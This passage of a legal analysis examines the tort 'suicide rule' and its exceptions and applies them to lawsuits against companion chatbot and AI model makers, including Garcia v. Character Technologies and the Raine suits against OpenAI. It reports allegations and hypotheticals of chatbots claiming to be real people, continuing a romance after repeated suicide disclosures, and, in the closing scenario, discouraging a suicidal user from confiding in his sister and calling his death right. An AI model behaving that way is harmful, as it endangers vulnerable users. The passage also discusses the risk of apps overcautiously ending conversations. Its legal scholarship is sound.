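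Another exception covers defendants who had a duty to prevent suicide. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), a hospital argued that a patient's suicide attempt was a superseding cause of his injuries. The Washington Court of Appeals rejected this argument because the hospital had known of the risk before it was careless, and that knowledge created its duty to protect him. As with the jail in *Joseph*, even an entirely voluntary suicide is hardly an abnormal result of failing to guard against it.

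Suppose Nora had gone into a psychiatric ward after the crash, and nurses who knew she was suicidal had left her unwatched. The hospital could not argue that her suicide broke the chain of causation. The van driver probably still could, because his duty was to drive carefully and he knew nothing about her state of mind.

The third exception concerns intentional wrongs. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the widow and children of Justin Tate alleged that the defendants had deliberately made threats and accusations against him, and that the distress led to his suicide. Duniway wrote that a careless defendant is liable only if the victim could not have decided against suicide. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress can be liable without proof of an uncontrollable impulse, even if the defendant did not want the victim to die. The law generally holds people liable for more remote consequences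 when they meant to do harm. In cases of intentional wrongs, most courts ask whether the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the suicide, according to the torts scholar Mark Geistfeld, writing in 2019 in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

If the van driver had set out to terrify Nora until she dropped her injury claim, her family could use this exception in a state that follows *Tate*. But Mungia cited decisions from Tennessee and Ohio that used the suicide rule to dismiss suits over suicides that followed repeated abuse.

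### Scott v. Amazon.com

Four people aged 17 to 27 died between April 2020 and May 2021 after buying the same lethal chemical on Amazon's website. Their families sued Amazon in Washington State. They alleged that:

- the chemical had no legitimate household use at the purity Amazon sold, yet Amazon sold it to anyone, without checking ages
- the site recommended other products that would assist a suicide to people who looked at the chemical, and Amazon sent those people reminder emails advertising them
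- Amazon deleted one-star reviews in which grieving relatives warned how people were using the chemical
- parents had been telling Amazon's customer service about such deaths since 2018, and Amazon had also received a letter from Congress
- Amazon kept selling the chemical after two other online marketplaces had removed it

In 2024, the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the trial judge's refusal to dismiss the suits. It accepted that Amazon owed its customers reasonable care. But it read *Arsnow* as barring liability for a suicide unless the defendant had a special relationship with the person or had caused a suicide that was not truly voluntary, and the families could show neither.

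On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously revived the suits in *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (Whitener, 2026). The court started from the general duty to use reasonable care about the foreseeable results of one's own acts. Because the families alleged that Amazon's sales practices had increased the danger, they did not need a special relationship. The court held that a jury should decide whether suicide was a foreseeable result of selling the chemical to these four customers.

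Whitener relied on *Hunt* to distinguish *Arsnow*. The taxi driver had no reason to expect a suicide when he hit Arsnow, whereas the families alleged that Amazon knew of the risk before it made the sales. She therefore held that *Arsnow* "does not control". The distinction is plausible, but it extends *Hunt* considerably. The hospital in *Hunt* knew that a particular patient was suicidal. Amazon allegedly knew that some buyers of this chemical were suicidal, but the allegations Whitener described do not show that anyone there knew this about these four buyers, and she did not discuss the difference.

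Amazon argued that a seller has no duty when a product's danger is obvious, and that earlier cases had refused to hold sellers liable for the foreseeable misuse of a product with no defect. It also saw no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a retailer to stop selling something. It warned that a single report might expose a retailer to liability, and that juries would in effect decide which well-made products people may buy.

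Whitener replied that misuse does not cancel a seller's duty. It is an affirmative defense, which the defendant has to raise and prove, and Amazon may still raise it. She also wrote that Amazon "overstates" the effect on other retailers of a ruling that only lets a suit continue. This answers the objection about precedent better than the one about frequency. The families allege years of warnings, far more than a single report, but the opinion does not establish whether a hardware store that hears of two or three deaths may keep selling the product.

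Three justices wrote separately. González thought a jury could find that Amazon's marketing was reckless or even intentional, which would bring the case closer to *Tate*. Mungia would have overruled *Arsnow*. He argued that people who kill themselves act under a kind of duress, because they see no other escape from their pain, and that suicide is therefore never voluntary in the legal sense. Gordon McCloud agreed with most of this but did not want to replace the rule that suicide almost always breaks the chain of causation with one that it never does, and would have left the question to the jury in each case.

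Whitener held that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause that defeats the families' claims under Washington's product liability statute, and she left *Arsnow* standing. *Washington Court allows claim against Amazon based on plaintiffs' decedent's suicide* (2026), a post on a torts blog, goes further than she did by describing the decision as a rejection of the suicide rule. She also had to assume that the families' allegations were true. The families still have to prove them, and a jury could still find that the suicides were unforeseeable.

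### Nevada's decision, and states that keep the rule

In the Nevada case, Dr. Zidrieck Valdes took his patient David Bourne off an anti-anxiety drug in May 2019 after new federal guidance advised against combining it with another drug Bourne was taking. Bourne killed himself that November and left a note blaming Valdes for stopping the drug without tapering it. His family's expert testified that withdrawal had led to the suicide. The trial judge ruled for Valdes under the suicide rule because the doctor did not have custody of Bourne.

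The Nevada Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Bourne v. Valdes* on June 12, 2025. A doctor owes a patient proper care whether or not the patient is in custody. If the care was negligent, the question is whether it made suicide reasonably foreseeable. An unforeseeable suicide is still a superseding cause and relieves the doctor of liability.

The Nevada justices ruled only on medical malpractice suits, as Bergquist (2025) explains in *Bourne vs. Valdes, M.D.*, a case summary for a Nevada law school. *Nevada Supreme Court abandons "suicide rule" and adopts proximate cause analysis* (2025), an earlier post on the same torts blog, welcomed the decision as a change for all suicide cases. Its title is also inaccurate, because Nevada had never adopted the rule. South Carolina's position is broader. Its Supreme Court denied that the state has any general rule that suicide always breaks the chain,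 in a passage quoted in HPY Law's *Can Text Messages Or An Airbag Cause A Suicide?*

Mississippi still applies a strict version of the rule. In *Truddle v. Baptist Memorial Hospital-DeSoto* (2014), its high court required the family in a malpractice suit to show both an intentional act by the defendant and a resulting irresistible impulse to commit suicide. Most states that follow the rule would accept either an intentional wrong or such an impulse. Oddly, the Nevada majority cited *Truddle* as supporting Bourne's family.

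### The case against the rule, and for it

Long (2019), in *Abolishing the Suicide Rule*, argued that courts should largely stop treating suicide as a special case. He traced the special treatment partly to the old view of suicide as immoral and partly to judges' ordinary worries about foreseeability and open-ended liability for emotional harm. He thought only the second concern belongs in negligence law, where general principles already address it. Long would let a family recover if it proved that the defendant's carelessness was "especially likely to result in suicide". He expected few families to prove this, because even experts cannot reliably identify who is at high risk.

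Geistfeld agreed with Long about the rule but thought more families would and should win. A company that carelessly exposes people to a carcinogen is liable to those who get cancer, even if nobody could have predicted which people would. Severe chronic pain similarly raises the likelihood of suicide, so someone who carelessly causes it can be liable without knowing which victim will die. Because few people hit by vans kill themselves, Nora's family would probably lose under Long's test, but they might well win under Geistfeld's.

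Mungia also saw no reason for suicide to remain a complete bar to recovery, since Washington's rule dates from the era of contributory negligence and the state switched to comparative fault in 1973. This argument is stronger than his claim that suicide is never voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with letting jurors assign the dead person a share of the fault.

One can reasonably defend the rule without calling suicide immoral. People carelessly hurt one another all the time, in traffic, at work and in their families, and a suicide usually has several causes that nobody can separate afterwards. Geistfeld conceded that we will not ordinarily know why a person did it. Grieving relatives may look for someone to blame, and jurors who know the outcome may think the warning signs were clearer than they were. A firm rule protects ordinary defendants from such trials, while the exceptions still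 allow claims against a negligent psychiatric ward or someone who deliberately torments the person who died.

In *Bourne*, six months had passed since Valdes stopped the drug. Bourne had told him the replacement was working and had denied suicidal thoughts, and when he died he had a drug in his system that Valdes had not prescribed. On these facts the dissent called the causal connection "remote and tenuous", much as Lucas had in *Nally*.

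However, a weak case like that may fail even without the suicide rule. Tennessee courts ask whether the suicide was foreseeable, and the state's Supreme Court still ruled for a man whose houseguest had killed herself. Her estate said he should have known she might be suicidal and had carelessly left something dangerous within reach. According to Justia's summary of *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019), the court reasoned that the evidence could not support a finding that her suicide was reasonably foreseeable, so it was a superseding cause. But he won only after the two sides had gathered evidence and gone through two appeals, whereas the railroad in *Scheffer* won on the complaint alone. Much of the suicide rule's value to a defendant with a good case is that it avoids that expense, but the rule may also prevent a family from ever seeing the defendant's records of what it knew.

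## How the precedents apply to companion chatbots

By late October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of court dockets. The most detailed ruling so far came from a federal judge in Florida, who had to decide only whether a mother's lawsuit could go ahead.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's companion app, Character.AI, lets users talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with one of its characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated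 his phone. He found it five days later and died soon after a last exchange with the character.

Judge Anne Conway had to treat these allegations as true when she ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. Garcia later attached the order to her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025).

Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that its control over the app was enough to create a duty, but Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this. Conway instead found a duty under Florida's rule that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions if they are in a position to control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the app's dangers, and Conway held that they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing it.

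Conway wrote much less about causation. On the claim that the company failed to warn of the app's dangers, she accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known about them. Conway did not consider whether his suicide was a superseding cause, so her order is not authority against the suicide rule.

Garcia also relied on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Conway held that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots produce. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output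 is speech "at this stage".

The case ended at that stage. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that they had 90 days to finalize it or reopen the case. On October 12, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company reorganize its debts under court supervision. Three days later, the plaintiffs permanently dismissed the suit. According to Moen, the docket does not give the terms. Conway's order does not bind other judges, and no appeals court will now review it.

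### Raine and the San Francisco cases

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant, although some people use it as a companion. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, and also allege negligence and wrongful death.

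A California court coordinated their suit with eleven others in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reported five deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, among the eight cases in the original request for coordination. Four of those five families also plead negligence per se, a doctrine that treats violating a safety law as carelessness. They cite a section of California's Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide.

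In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It contended that he had shown risk factors, including suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had misused the service in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No jury has tested these contentions or the family's account.

By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Rulings elsewhere have been procedural. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the judge decided only whether the case had to wait for the state courts, according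 to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge as making false claims about safety. To prove deception, a state may not need to show that OpenAI caused a particular death, so these suits could succeed without resolving any legal question about suicide.

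### Design as misfeasance

Conway's ruling on duty is in substance about misfeasance, since it rests on a risk the defendants created. California and Washington judges could reason the same way under *Brown* and *Scott v. Amazon*, which require no special relationship when the defendant increased the risk. This is the families' best argument because it avoids the *Nally* holding that knowledge without control creates no duty.

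Plaintiffs must show that the app made the user's position worse. Conway did not examine this point closely, and on her reasoning almost anyone who releases a product with known risks owes a duty. A stricter judge might ask, as Neuman did in the Iowa dormitory case, how the user would have fared without the defendant's involvement. Some of Garcia's allegations pass that test. She alleged that the company gave its characters human mannerisms and that many of them insisted they were real people. Without the app, Sewell could not have formed the attachment. Her allegation that the company had no means of notifying an adult is weaker, because no adult would have been notified if Sewell had confided in a diary instead.

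Most of the alleged harm came through words, so the First Amendment is again at issue. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman called Conway's doubt that chatbot output is speech plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together. He also rejected her distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He added that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks that the government may not constitutionally require. The US Supreme Court weakened that last argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. FIRE, a free-speech organization, says on its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have for decades rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds.

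In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne records sued the singer and the record company. The California Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment barred the suit because the songs were neither intended nor likely to cause an imminent suicide. It also found that the defendants owed no duty, because the death was not a foreseeable result of releasing the music. But the judges emphasized that a recording involves no live interaction with a particular listener. A chatbot, by contrast, generates each reply for one user, often in response to what that user has just disclosed.

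Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's output is speech, and Conway's refusal to call it that is the part of her order least likely to last. But classifying the output as speech does not decide the case, because courts hear malpractice suits against therapists, who also work mostly in words.

The strength of the defense may depend on which of the chatbot's statements a family sues over. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT steered his 15-year-old son, Mathias, toward dark philosophical ideas, and that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. *McCollum* would protect a publisher who printed those ideas, but it offers much less protection for a reply to a boy who asks whether he should kill himself.

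### An app compared with Nally's pastors

A family that cannot prove the app made things worse must show that the company had an affirmative duty to act, which requires a special relationship. The company has no more control over a user than the pastors had. It cannot search his room or keep him in sight, and he can close the app and call a friend. It can interrupt or end the conversation, and it may know how to reach a parent. That might satisfy Kruger's looser description of a special relationship, but it is far less control than a jail has.

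The company may know much more than the pastors did, since it can store and scan every message and they knew only what Nally chose to tell them. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father who sued in March 2026 alleges that his adult son's account drew 38 flags for sensitive content in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. But an automated flag is not quite the same as a pastor hearing a confession. If no employee read the flags, a court would have to decide whether the company actually knew anything.

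Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for its premium version, which helps the families' claims. Lucas's worry about discouraging volunteers does not apply to a business that charges customers, and such a business can also spread the cost of safeguards across them.

In footnote 8 of *Nally*, the court did not rule out claims against counselors who hold themselves out as professionals. Garcia alleged that Character.AI often recommended characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and that Sewell talked with one described as a licensed therapist. The alleged labeling is closer to holding oneself out as a professional than anything the pastors did. But users can write their own characters, so the company may deny that it made the claims in the labels. Conway also observed that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed any of the characters held a license.

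This argument is therefore weak for most adults. It is stronger for children because of *Eisel*, the Maryland case in which school counselors allegedly kept a girl's suicide threats from her father. Sewell's parents had enough control over him to take away his phone, but they did not know what he was typing into it.

### Lior's duty to warn or protect

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Anat Lior (2026) proposes that courts create the missing duty by adapting *Tarasoff*, which requires therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. She starts from a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's account months earlier and considered contacting the authorities, but decided against it. In a Florida suit over another shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's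 Crimes*).

The duty Lior proposes would apply only to conversations that a company's automated systems flag as dangerous, and it might require the company to restrict the account, call the authorities or alert an emergency contact. She would extend it to self-harm, but she concedes that there may be no obvious person to warn and suggests that even adults might have to name a contact in advance. An advantage is that judges could treat the case as ordinary negligence without deciding whether a chatbot is a product.

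The main drawback of a duty to prevent suicide is the loss of privacy. An AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist hears. Lior warns that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance and give governments access to the data those companies collect. It could also lead companies to stop monitoring so that they never learn of a danger, although she expects courts to reject willful blindness.

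Mistakes would also be common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. Very few of them would die by suicide that week, so nearly all alerts to families or police would concern people who would have survived anyway, and the resulting visits would leave some of them worse off.

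Lior argues that disclosure is easier to justify online than in therapy because confidentiality norms are weaker online. This is the least convincing part of her case. Many people presumably confide in a chatbot because they expect no human to find out. If the chatbot could alert their families, they might stay silent, much as the *Bellah* judges feared that patients would avoid treatment.

### California's companion chatbot law

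A California statute, SB 243, has imposed a more modest duty since January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it may well include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

An operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law does not require anyone to notify parents or the police.

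Anyone who suffers an actual injury as a result of a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of their damages or $1,000 per violation. A family could therefore sue without proving a special relationship, but it would still have to prove that the death resulted from the violation. An operator that displayed a crisis line every time would have a good defense to at least part of the claim. The law came too late to cover the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Mathias Habib died in April 2026, but he lived in Lebanon, and a court might hold that the legislature meant to protect only Californians.

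SB 243 may matter most as evidence of public policy, which both Lucas and Rodowsky looked for in statutes. A California judge weighing the Rowland factors in a chatbot case now has a statute that points toward a duty.

The older Penal Code section is less useful to the San Francisco families because it requires deliberate encouragement of suicide. The law does not recognize intent in software, so the families would have to show that people at OpenAI meant to encourage suicide. The court in *McCollum* rejected a claim under the same section for lack of such intent.

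### The suicide rule and its exceptions

A company that owed a duty can still argue that the user's own act was a superseding cause. Of the three exceptions, the one for defendants with a duty to prevent suicide is the most promising for families. A company whose system has repeatedly flagged one user resembles the hospital in *Hunt* more than Amazon did in *Scott*, because the warnings concern a particular person.

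Families would find it harder to prove an uncontrollable impulse, because weeks of reflective conversation look more like deliberation. *Tate* requires that the defendant intended to cause serious distress, and a company that designs an app to hold people's attention does not ordinarily intend that. Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact.

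Suicide has many causes, as OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier risk factors illustrates. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes it difficult for a family to show that the person would probably have lived without the chatbot. Chatbot cases do have a record that most suicides lack. If the family can get the messages, they show what the user wrote and how the system replied. Garcia told the senators that her lawyers had reviewed her son's final messages but that the company would not let her see them, calling them trade secrets.

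OpenAI can present the 100 prompts to seek help as reasonable care. The Raines can reply that the company had ample notice, because its system responded to danger more than 100 times and then carried on with the conversation. OpenAI would have to prove misuse if the court followed *Scott*. A California jury could reduce the damages for misuse without rejecting the claim.

### Three invented users

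Helen, a hypothetical 42-year-old, asks a general-purpose assistant to improve a job application and mentions that she has sometimes thought about suicide. The assistant gives her a crisis number and finishes editing the application. She dies by suicide three weeks later. If her family sued, they would almost certainly lose, because the assistant did not worsen her position, one remark creates no special relationship, and the referral probably satisfies SB 243. Even if the assistant had ignored the remark, the family would struggle to show that the crisis number would have saved her.

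The fear that liability will make apps refuse help is also most persuasive in Helen's case. If a single remark could lead to a lawsuit, the easiest precaution would be to end every conversation that touches on suicide, including those with people who have nobody else to talk to. Lucas had the same worry about pastors. This concern is a good reason not to impose a duty at the first mention of suicide, but it hardly excuses a company whose product urges people to die, since the company can prevent that without ending these conversations.

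Owen is 15 and pays for a companion app. On eleven evenings in a month, he tells his favorite character that he plans to kill himself. The company's software flags each conversation, and the app displays a crisis line every time, but the character then resumes the romance. His parents don't know about any of this. Owen's family could argue misfeasance if the app's design deepened his isolation. They also have the best available case for a special relationship, because the company had information that his parents lacked and could have acted on. His stated plans would meet the test Kafker set for universities if flags count as actual knowledge. If a court recognized the duty, the suicide rule would probably not defeat the claim. A California judge could still dismiss it under *Nally*. Lior's proposal is aimed at cases like this one.

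Daniel, who is 30, tells a companion chatbot that he is suicidal and is thinking of confiding in his sister. The chatbot discourages him from telling her and describes his death as the right decision. No system flags the exchange. This is misfeasance on any definition, so *Nally* is no obstacle, and *McCollum* helps the company little because the replies addressed one man's stated plan. The family's difficulty is causation. If a friend had sent Daniel the same messages on purpose, prosecutors could charge the friend under the Penal Code, and the family could invoke *Tate*. Because nobody at the company meant to send them, in a state that keeps the suicide rule the family would need evidence that the company knew its chatbot gave such replies to suicidal users and left it running. Without that evidence, they could lose even if they proved a more serious wrong than the one in Owen's case.
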